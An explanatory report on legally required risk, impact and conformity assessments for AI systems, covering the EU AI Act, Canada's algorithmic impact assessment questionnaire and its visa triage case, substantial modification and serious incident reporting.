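# Risk and impact assessments over the life of an AI system: what the law requires at deployment, after changes and after incidents

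## What these assessments are and when they fall due

An AI risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Laws in the European Union, Canada and parts of the United States now require these assessments, or similar ones, from providers and deployers. Providers, which US statutes call developers, build an AI system or model, or have it built, and offer it under their own name. Deployers use the system in their own work, for example to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most of the duties concern either high-risk systems or the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk systems by a list of sensitive purposes and by their role in the safety of regulated products. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks and be built into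 many different products.

### Five kinds of document

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes an AI system that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department into high and low priority. Before selling it, the provider would write a risk assessment. The system might rank a seriously ill patient too low, and it might do so more often for old patients than for young ones. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the provider has to estimate both. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), developers use the estimate to rank risks and check whether any of them crosses a threshold that requires action. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) includes reputational damage to the organisation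 among the risks to consider, so a company could write a long assessment that mostly covers its own reputation and very little about patients.

An impact assessment is a documented judgement of how a particular use of a system will affect particular people and their rights. For the hospital, that means asking which patients will wait longer once the software sets the order, whether a patient or relative can challenge a ranking, and what happens to people whose records contain little information. In practice, the terms "risk assessment" and "impact assessment" overlap, and different statutes may use different terms for the same exercise.

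A conformity assessment checks a product against a fixed list of legal requirements before it goes on sale. The EU's list for high-risk systems includes risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Depending on the system, the provider carries out the check itself or brings in an independent body. Because risk management is on the list, the provider's risk assessment becomes part of the evidence. Passing the assessment does not settle whether a particular buyer should use the system. A hospital, for example, would still have to consider its own patients and how many nurses it has on a night shift.

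Audits bring in outside scrutiny, usually once a system is in use, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023). An auditor may test a system's outputs for bias, or may only check that a company completed the required steps. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst doubts that a firm line separates audits from impact assessments, and argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that the kind of question asked matters more. An open question, such as "why did you choose these data, and what do you expect to follow from that?", can reveal problems that a checklist misses because its author had not thought of them. He cites a satirical paper that applies several audit frameworks to a proposal for turning elderly people into food, and certifies the selection algorithm as fair, accountable and transparent.

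An incident report describes harm that has already happened, including what went wrong, when and who was affected. Depending on the law, the provider or the deployer must file it with an authority, often before anyone fully knows the cause.

Many laws put duties on both providers and deployers because they know different things. The provider of the triage system knows the training data, the design choices and the test results, while the hospital knows which patients it sees and whether tired staff ever overrule the system. *Recital 93*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes deployers as best placed to spot risks that nobody foresaw during development, because they know the context of use and the people affected. The EU therefore expects some deployers, such as public bodies, banks and insurers, to assess a system's effect on fundamental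 rights before they start using it, as the European Commission's *Recital 96* explains.

But the deployer cannot do this well without information from the provider. Selbst imagines a condition that doctors miss 20% of the time and an opaque diagnostic tool that misses it 15% of the time. Using the tool saves lives, so no court would call the hospital negligent. Yet the staff cannot tell which patients the tool misses, and those patients have no remedy. If the provider had documented the groups for whom the tool works badly, the staff would know when to second-guess it.

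### Where the idea came from

These assessments are modelled on environmental impact assessments. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects, and the alternatives to them, before going ahead. An agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers them in a final version. Private companies' projects went through the same process if they needed federal money or a federal permit. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the act was "essentially procedural", meaning that an agency had to examine the damage but could then proceed. Privacy law adopted the method, with privacy impact assessments for US federal agencies from 2002 and, later, data protection impact assessments for companies in the EU. Proposals for algorithmic impact assessments followed, some modelled directly on the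 environmental act, and Canada's government adopted a questionnaire version for its own agencies. Selbst, who traces this history, thinks the method suits cases where a project's effects are hard to measure, only its makers have the knowledge to estimate them, and those makers have little reason to do so unprompted.

### The three moments that start a duty

A release, a significant change or a serious incident commonly triggers a duty to assess or report. The EU scheme for high-risk systems covers all three. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), a system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes to market and again if it changes substantially, and serious incidents must be reported to the authorities. Providers do not yet have to meet all of these requirements, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations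 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*, 2026).

Assessing a system before release is useful partly because the team can more easily drop a bad data source or redesign a feature then, before anyone has been hurt. The team may have to repeat the assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the expected sequence for the most capable models: the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the release, or recalls a model already on the market.

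A significant change after release triggers the duty to assess again, though each law defines such a change differently. The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification", which it took from product law, where one example is altering a machine in a way that creates a new hazard. For an AI system, the change must be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the legal requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The law treats a system changed in this way as a new one. This gives providers a reason to plan ahead, since a change they described and assessed at the outset does not require a new assessment.

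A serious incident calls for a quick report and a longer investigation. Authorities want to hear about it while the facts are fresh and others may be in danger. The investigation ought to return to the original assessment, since the harm is evidence that somebody misjudged or missed a risk. Other installations may also need attention. In Ferrario's example, the provider has licensed the triage system to twelve healthcare institutions, and after a failure in one of them the authorities must decide whether the other eleven also need a fix or a withdrawal.

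Some risks arise without any of these events. In Ferrario's hospital example, problems begin when a respiratory disease breaks out and hits older patients hardest. The software is unchanged, but the patients no longer resemble the people in the training data. A duty triggered only by modifications would miss this, so there is reason to add periodic review or continuous monitoring. The AI Act requires providers to keep collecting and analysing performance data for as long as a high-risk system is in use, and California requires its largest developers to submit summaries of certain assessments every quarter.

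### Why one assessment is not enough for AI

The rest of the hospital case shows how poorly a single inspection suits AI. The provider responds to the outbreak by repeatedly retraining the model overnight on new hospital data for about a month. It adds constraints meant to reduce disparities between age groups, and a feature that explains each ranking by stating what would have changed it. The hospital's own engineers also change the system through a separate interface, outside the provider's oversight. Accuracy holds steady, but clinicians notice that the explanations have become uninformative and no longer help them talk to families. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians want a full and expensive reassessment.

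Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its set of commitments (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and the degree to which it meets them. The triage system has probably become a new one by that test, unless the original documentation provided for the changes. The example is hypothetical, but the problem is general, because thirty nights of retraining may add up to a significant change even if no single night's retraining looks significant. Providers are most likely to cite stable accuracy in their defence, but that does not settle whether the system is still the same.

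A provider also cannot assess the engineers' alterations if it never sees them. This is common with general-purpose models, which other companies fine-tune (train further on their own data) and build into products that the original developer may never hear of. Even when the model stays the same, a new use can make an assessment inadequate. For example, an assessment of a tool that summarises meetings is of little help once somebody uses the tool to rank job applicants.

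Internal use is even harder to cover under laws that time assessments from a model's release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, and these internal versions may have wider access or weaker safety filters than the public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says such models do AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models and maintain core infrastructure. A mistake in this work can carry over into every later product.

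Whether existing law covers this period depends partly on interpretation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. That is somewhat encouraging, though a reading that a court might adopt is weaker than an explicit duty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that the blurred boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let a company run an operational system internally with no obligations.

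### What makes a record usable

An assessment that people may need to consult after an accident needs to state its date, the version of the system it covers and the assumptions it relies on. The date shows whether the company wrote it before the release or after the trouble began. The version number identifies the system assessed, since after a month of overnight retraining "the triage model" could mean any of about thirty versions. Stated assumptions let readers check whether the conclusions still hold. If the provider wrote that incoming patients would resemble those in the training data, anyone reading the assessment during an outbreak that brought in different patients could see that its conclusions no longer held.

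A named person should also answer for the contents. The AI Act's Annex IV, as published by Better Regulation (2024), requires test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", along with a description of any changes planned in advance. The organisation has to keep the record for a long, fixed period, since a skewed ranking of patients or job applicants may take years to come to light. Selbst would add the reasons for each major choice to the record. Design decisions in a complex system interact, so without a note of what the designers chose and why, an investigator may never work out which decision caused the failure.

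Finally, someone outside the organisation must be entitled to read the assessment. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) starts from a standard account of accountability, in which an actor has to explain itself to a forum, such as a regulator, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. If the assessment never leaves the company, no such forum can examine it.

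### The worry about form-filling

The organisation that writes the assessment usually wants the product on the market. It also holds most of the relevant information, so it has considerable freedom to choose what to look for and what to record. Selbst expects firms to use that freedom, citing Lauren Edelman's research into American employment law. Edelman found that companies met vague anti-discrimination duties by setting up offices and training programmes, many of which had little substance, and that judges accepted these as evidence of compliance. Metcalf and colleagues identify a worse incentive. A company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about, so a thorough assessment may become evidence against it, and it is safer not knowing. Paying an outside assessor helps only somewhat, since assessors depend on the goodwill of the companies that hire them.

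The standard reply is that a written prediction can be checked against what happened. Suppose the provider recorded equal performance across age groups, but performance turned out to be unequal during the outbreak. An investigator could then ask who tested this, on which data, and who signed the assessment. Selbst concedes that assessments will often fail, at least in the short term, to make firms think about social harm early. But he argues that regulators can still learn something from the documents, and that this benefit "does not require full compliance to be successful".

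This is right only if the prediction is specific enough to turn out wrong. Almost no disaster could disprove a statement such as "We consider the residual risk acceptable." It also depends on who checks the prediction, and the two papers disagree about that. Selbst fears that publication would lead firms to write vaguer documents. He is open to confidential review by a regulator, but admits that industry can more easily capture a regulator that works in private. Metcalf and colleagues think that a regulator dealing only with a company will gradually adopt the company's view unless the public can read the record and challenge both of them in court. Neither paper could draw on experience with the AI Act or the American laws on frontier models, which came later.

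### Five questions for any regime

A duty to assess can be strict on paper and weak in use, or the reverse. Five questions help to tell which:

1. **What triggers the duty?** It may be a release, a change, an incident or a date in the calendar, and the wording may or may not reach use inside the company.
2. **How long is there?** A deadline that runs from the event is stricter than one that runs from the day the company becomes aware of it.
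3. **Who receives the record?** Some laws have it sent to an authority as a matter of course. Under others the company keeps it on file until somebody asks.
4. **Does the public see it?** People affected by a system may get the whole document, a summary or nothing.
5. **What follows if the record is missing or false?** An authority can establish fairly easily that a document does not exist. To show that an existing one is false, it needs independent evidence of what the company knew.

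## Canada's published assessments of government decision systems

Since April 2020, the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required Canada's federal departments to assess their own decision-making software and publish the results. The directive is issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the committee of ministers that oversees the civil service. Private companies have no equivalent duty. A bill that would have regulated them, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed before the 2025 federal election, according to *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026).

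The directive covers any tool that makes, or helps make, an administrative decision about a client, meaning a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing a benefit application, admitting someone to the country or opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The directive does not cover systems still in testing.

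A tool does not have to be AI to fall under these rules. Immigration officers have used a program called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files into short summaries (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, *Is This Not Enough?*, 2026). Lawyers complained that refusals had become generic. The immigration department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. The first two points matter little under the directive, which defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement. It is less clear when a summary starts to assist the officer's judgement.

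### From answers to an impact level

The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps taken to reduce that risk. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance gave the numbers as 51 and 34. The current guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, sets out the scoring. Risk answers can add up to 169 points:

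- 55 for the data, including whether the system uses personal information
- 52 for the impact on people's rights, health, finances and so on
- 22 for the project, including the reasons for automating
- 17 for the system and who built it
- 15 for the algorithm, including how easily staff can explain its outputs
- 8 for the type of decision

A department can earn up to 77 points for its mitigation answers, 10 of them for consulting people and 67 for measures such as audit trails, bias checks and a way to appeal. If it reaches 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from its risk score, and otherwise it deducts nothing.

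The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. The last two columns of the table below follow the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | The system | Nobody |
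| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, permanent | A human | The Treasury Board |

Other duties grow with the level. From Level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review the system, or at least two at the highest level, and the department must publish the review or a summary. From Level II the department must also provide a plain-language notice wherever people use the service, and at higher levels it must publish a description of the system as well. At the lowest level a general explanation of common outcomes is enough, but at higher levels the department must give anyone refused a benefit or service an explanation with the decision.

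The 15% deduction can change these duties by lowering a system's impact level. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. The software may then make the final decision, and under the 2023 text the deputy head need not approve it. A department, which scores its own answers, can therefore use audit trails and consultations to remove the requirement for a human decision-maker, although good safeguards may justify lighter rules.

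A worse problem is that, under the guidance, a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown answer earns no credit, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. Metcalf and colleagues warned that companies may find it safer not to know about a danger, and the guidance gives departments a similar incentive.

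### The assessment of visa triage

The immigration department uses a system to sort applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas. Das and colleagues examined its published assessment, which uses the current set of 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. According to the department's answers, the system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer still screens each applicant for admissibility and makes the final decision, without seeing the system's rules or analysis.

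The department reported that the system draws personal information from several sources, which raises the risk score. It said the algorithm is not difficult to interpret, which keeps the score down. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law. For mitigation, it listed bias testing, audit trails and a log of officers' overrides, and said it had consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner's office. Many of the supporting documents are not public.

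The result was Level II, meaning a final score of roughly 44 to 84 out of 169. That level required a peer review, and the National Research Council, a federal research body, carried it out. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that a person can follow, and praised its transparency. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because the alternatives would have been harder to explain.

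The assessment contains much less about how sorting affects applicants. Das and colleagues found little detail on which features of an application the system uses, how it defines the tiers or how a tier affects processing. To learn what applicants experience, they collected 3,227 posts in September 2025 from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups specific to these visas, about 5% of the total. Some applicants wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but they had been refused once and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

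These posts come from people who chose to write on Reddit, and they cannot show that the triage system caused any delay or refusal. But they do show that waiting can seriously harm an applicant. A system that never refuses anyone could still make some people wait longer than others, so the promise to automate only favourable findings does not by itself justify "little to no impact". To justify that description, the department would also need to publish waiting times for each tier.

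### When the assessment falls due

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and the resulting level determines which safeguards the team builds. It completes the questionnaire again just before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the team built. The department publishes this final version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the government's website for public data.

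After launch, the department must review and update the assessment on a schedule it chooses and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The guidance suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that affect many people or operate in fast-changing conditions, but sets no minimum frequency. The directive also does not define how large a change in functionality must be to require an update. For example, the National Research Council endorsed retraining the visa model every three months, but the 2023 text leaves open whether a retrained model needs a new assessment.

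That text also does not require departments to carry out a new assessment or report to an outside authority just because a decision caused harm, though they must monitor outcomes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a partial remedy, under which departments would record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overruled the system, and use these records to find and correct problems.

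The government has amended the directive three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 amendments extended it to services inside government, such as hiring, and required departments to publish both the assessment and the findings of the peer review before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). They also required scheduled reviews, which officials had recommended in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

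The latest amendments date from 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says they strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The questionnaire now has more detailed questions and more room to explain impacts. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, an article by a consultancy that sells help with these assessments. The article adds that deputy ministers must now personally authorise Level II systems as well as Level III ones.

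### If a department does not comply

Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board may respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows. The directive refers to a separate framework for the consequences, which can apply to institutions or individual officials. The directive sets no fine for a missing or false assessment and does not automatically suspend the system. The 2024 draft amendments left out the section on consequences, but changing the directive could not remove the Board's powers under the act.

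The secretariat that wrote the rules also maintains the questionnaire, advises departments on their answers and oversees compliance. No independent regulator takes part. Button, a consultancy, reports that the directive's periodic reviews identified the lack of independent enforcement as a weakness. Button also says the directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making.

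People affected by a decision can use only existing appeals, because the directive requires departments to offer "any applicable recourse options" but creates none of its own. A published assessment could still help an applicant's lawyer, who can compare the department's answers with how it handled the case.

### What is known about practice

To measure how many departments comply, we would need to know how many assessments were published and how many systems needed one. The portal makes the assessments public, but the second number is much harder to find. In November 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced the federal government's first register of AI uses, which appeared to provide that number (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register and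 found that about 39%, or some 160, were in production.

Many of those 160 systems are translation aids, search tools and chatbots that make no decisions about people, so the total does not show how many assessments are due. The register may also omit some covered systems, because the directive applies to simple rule-based software too. The entries include details such as a system's purpose, developer, data sources and status, but the fields the study lists do not include an impact level or a link to an assessment.

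The study found that 86% of the systems are for use inside government, but an internal tool can still affect the public. Examples include the visa triage system and a tool that helps staff with Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, by finding claims that a recalculation would not change.

The register also has gaps. It covers 42 of more than 200 institutions, and about a quarter of the entries do not specify their data. The government calls it an early version. Because it was compiled partly from the published assessments, it is a poor independent check on whether any are missing. A public consultation on improving the register ended in March 2026, and the government promised in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* to report on the results that autumn.

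There is even less evidence about updates. The Open Government Portal shows when a department released each record and when somebody last modified it. Veterans Affairs Canada released its assessment of a mental health benefit in December 2022, and the record changed on 20 November 2024. The change may reflect a reassessment, or it may have been routine website maintenance, since the record for the blank questionnaire, which belongs to a different institution, changed the next day. A modification date cannot show that anyone reconsidered the risks unless the department also publishes the old and new answers side by side.

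Studies of the assessments' quality have mostly been critical. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found little explanation of why the system might cause harm. Much of the form consisted of yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, including one on whether the stakes of the decision were very high. The visa assessment has a similar problem, because only nine of its 65 risk questions invite a long answer.

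Departments can give weak answers even when they have more room to write. The Employment Insurance tool's assessment, published as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, includes a question about how the department will keep the system to its intended purpose. The department first stresses the importance of following the Treasury Board's rules, which it has to do anyway. It then mentions something an investigator could check, which is that staff manually review a random sample of the claims in which the model expects no change.

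Departments may have struggled partly because nobody told them what a good answer looked like. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told parliamentarians that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet but that it "wasn't developed" (openparliament.ca). A precise percentage can also make a department's guesses look more reliable than they are. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that numerical scores can create risks when users make errors or misread them, especially if guidance is lacking.

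### Whether assessment changes the design

Defenders of the questionnaire can reply that it helps most before publication. A team that completes it at the start of a project learns that a high score will require outside experts, senior approval and a human decision-maker. The team may then drop a sensitive data source or leave refusals to staff. If so, counting published assessments misses most of the directive's benefit, and a short, unremarkable assessment may describe a system that was made safer early on.

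The visa system fits this account fairly well. It automates only favourable findings, and the department chose a model it could explain over more complex ones its reviewers had suggested. But the department may have had other reasons for both choices. Automated refusals would invite court challenges with or without a questionnaire, and the decision tree was already in place when the reviewers suggested alternatives. The peer review does not settle the question, because the reviewers concentrated on the modelling and paid little attention to how officers make decisions. Under the 2024 draft, experts would have reviewed the assessment itself as well as the system.

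The most direct test would be to compare the two versions of the questionnaire that each department completes. If the first described a risky feature that was gone by the second, the questionnaire might have helped remove it, particularly if the team's recorded reasons supported this. If the answers changed but the system did not, the department might simply have learned how to get a lower score. The public cannot make this comparison because the directive requires departments to publish only the final results. Publishing the design-stage version as well would take little extra work, since the department should already have it.

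## The EU AI Act's duties on makers of high-risk systems

Unlike Canada's directive, which binds only government departments, the EU's AI Act also covers private companies, and it puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs would have to write a technical file on the software, check the software against the law before selling it, and keep the file up to date afterwards, because recruitment is one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. A company based outside the EU has the same duties if it sells there, under Article 2 as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the start of the duties for this kind of software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

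### The technical file

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to document how it does so. The provider must first identify the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse. For example, the CV tool might rank women lower because most past hires were men, or a recruiter might misuse it by rejecting everyone below a cut-off without reading their CVs. The provider must design out such risks as far as is technically feasible, control the ones that remain and inform buyers about them. Before the sale, it must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, which prevents it from choosing thresholds to fit the results.

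Article 9 requires the provider to revisit its risk assessment after launch, using data from real use. But the provider decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", a word the Act does not define. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design, development or technical information. The risk that a retailer employs too few recruiters to check the rankings, for example, belongs in the retailer's own assessment.

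The provider must finish the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it current (Article 11). Annex IV lists what goes into it:

- the system's purpose, its version and how it relates to earlier versions
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned and labelled them
- test results, including accuracy for particular groups of people
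- the arrangements for human oversight
- the risk management process, the changes made over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale

The Omnibus lets smaller companies give all this information in a simplified form, which the Commission is to design. The same applies to "small mid-cap" companies, a new category for those with fewer than 750 employees, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But a company's size is a poor measure of how much harm its software can do, since a firm of fifty people could rank applicants for hundreds of employers.

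The system must also record events automatically while it runs (Article 12). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19) and the technical documentation for ten years (Article 18). If an applicant learns after a year that the tool ranked her low, the documentation could still help her by showing how the provider tested the model, but the log of what happened to her CV might be gone. The ten years run from the day the system goes on the market, so a system that stays in use for longer could outlast the duty to keep its documentation.

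### The check before sale

For recruitment software and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself (Article 43). Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority to carry out these assessments. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

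The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. The public can read the database entry, which includes the system's purpose and usually its instructions for use, but not the risk assessment or the test results. National authorities can demand the whole file as well as the training and test data (Article 74), so they could repeat the provider's tests to check the results. But nobody outside the company has to read the CV tool's file before the tool starts ranking applicants.

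Some providers can avoid these duties by concluding that a system with a listed purpose poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work (Article 6(3)). The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the registration, so the public will see only the conclusion. Authorities can still request the full assessment and overrule it. The exception does not cover any system that profiles people, so the CV tool could not use it.

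### Monitoring and correction

Article 72 requires the provider of the CV tool to keep collecting data on its performance. Useful data would include shortlisting rates for men and women, complaints, and cases in which recruiters overrode the ranking. Employers hold most of this information, so the provider needs their cooperation. The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start.

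Checking for ethnic bias is harder because the provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers to use the data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, an investigator may be able to read the test results but not repeat the test.

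If the provider has reason to think that a system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers (Article 20). If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities. A worrying test result or a near miss (an event that could have become a serious incident but did not) can trigger these duties before anyone is harmed.

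### When a change makes a new system

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the same user continues to use the system.

After a change, the provider can reuse some of its earlier work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. Under the guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change did not affect.

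Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes, so a sentence such as "we may retrain the model from time to time" should not be enough.

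CERRE applies the test to a CV-screening tool that a retailer has bought and that was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The first change to the tool is routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications. Suppose the provider planned for this in its file and committed to release a new version only if the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women differed by no more than three percentage points. A version with a gap of two points is a planned change, and the provider only has to record the check and update the file. A version with a gap of eight points falls outside what the provider assessed, so the provider could not rely on the plan to release it, and the version might well fail a new assessment too.

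Next, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. According to CERRE, the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. A plan to retrain on similar data would hardly cover a different model. The provider could have stated that it would adopt newer models, but it could not have tested one that did not yet exist. At best, it could have specified the tests that any successor would have to pass. The Act does not make clear whether that counts as foreseeing the change, and many providers will face the question because developers replace their models so often. Higher average accuracy would not settle the question either, because results for older applicants could still get worse.

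In the last change, the retailer's HR department reconfigures the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. The Act lists promotion as a separate use, and the vendor never tested the model on this kind of data.

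This time the retailer made the change, so it becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25 and needs its own technical file. The vendor must help, which under the Omnibus includes providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But CERRE finds no rule that directly requires the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor may not know its help is needed.

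Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Both steps can change who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series, and all of them would benefit from a narrow definition of "substantial modification". But CERRE also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, a safeguard that would add to companies' work. The check would help with cases like the nightly retraining in Ferrario's hospital example.

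A periodic check of each system would still miss some problems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor releases a planned and documented update that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, and it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. But each vendor sees only part of the chain, and only the hospital may be able to see all of it.

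The scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. If a company builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff use an office assistant to summarise CVs and then start asking it to compare the candidates. On a strict reading, thousands of employers could become providers without noticing, while a lenient reading could let employers get much the same ranking from a general assistant without anyone preparing a file. In June 2026 the AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification and the division of duties between companies.

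### Reporting a serious incident

When a high-risk system causes serious harm, the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where the harm occurred. *Article 73* sets the deadlines, and Article 3(49) lists the harms that must be reported. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued in September 2025, explains how the Commission reads both provisions.

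| Harm | Examples or tests in the draft guidance | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A wrong analysis of a scan could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | A hospital stay, or temporary or permanent impairment | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Loss of a power substation that would take years to replace | 2 days |
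| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property no longer usable for its purpose, or contaminated water | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The days count from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a provider cannot wait until it has finished investigating. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident they have identified. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's duties pass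 to the deployer.

The two-day limit could apply to the CV tool. Roughly, a breach is widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two other member states, or if the same operator causes it in at least three at the same time. A vendor whose tool rejected women in Spain, Italy and Poland might therefore have two days to report it instead of fifteen.

Under the draft, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Indirect causes count, even when a human made the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only those who remain. Whether a rejected woman would otherwise have got the job should not matter for the report, because the listed harm is the breach of her rights. The draft excludes harm caused by users'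 wrong and unexpected use of a system.

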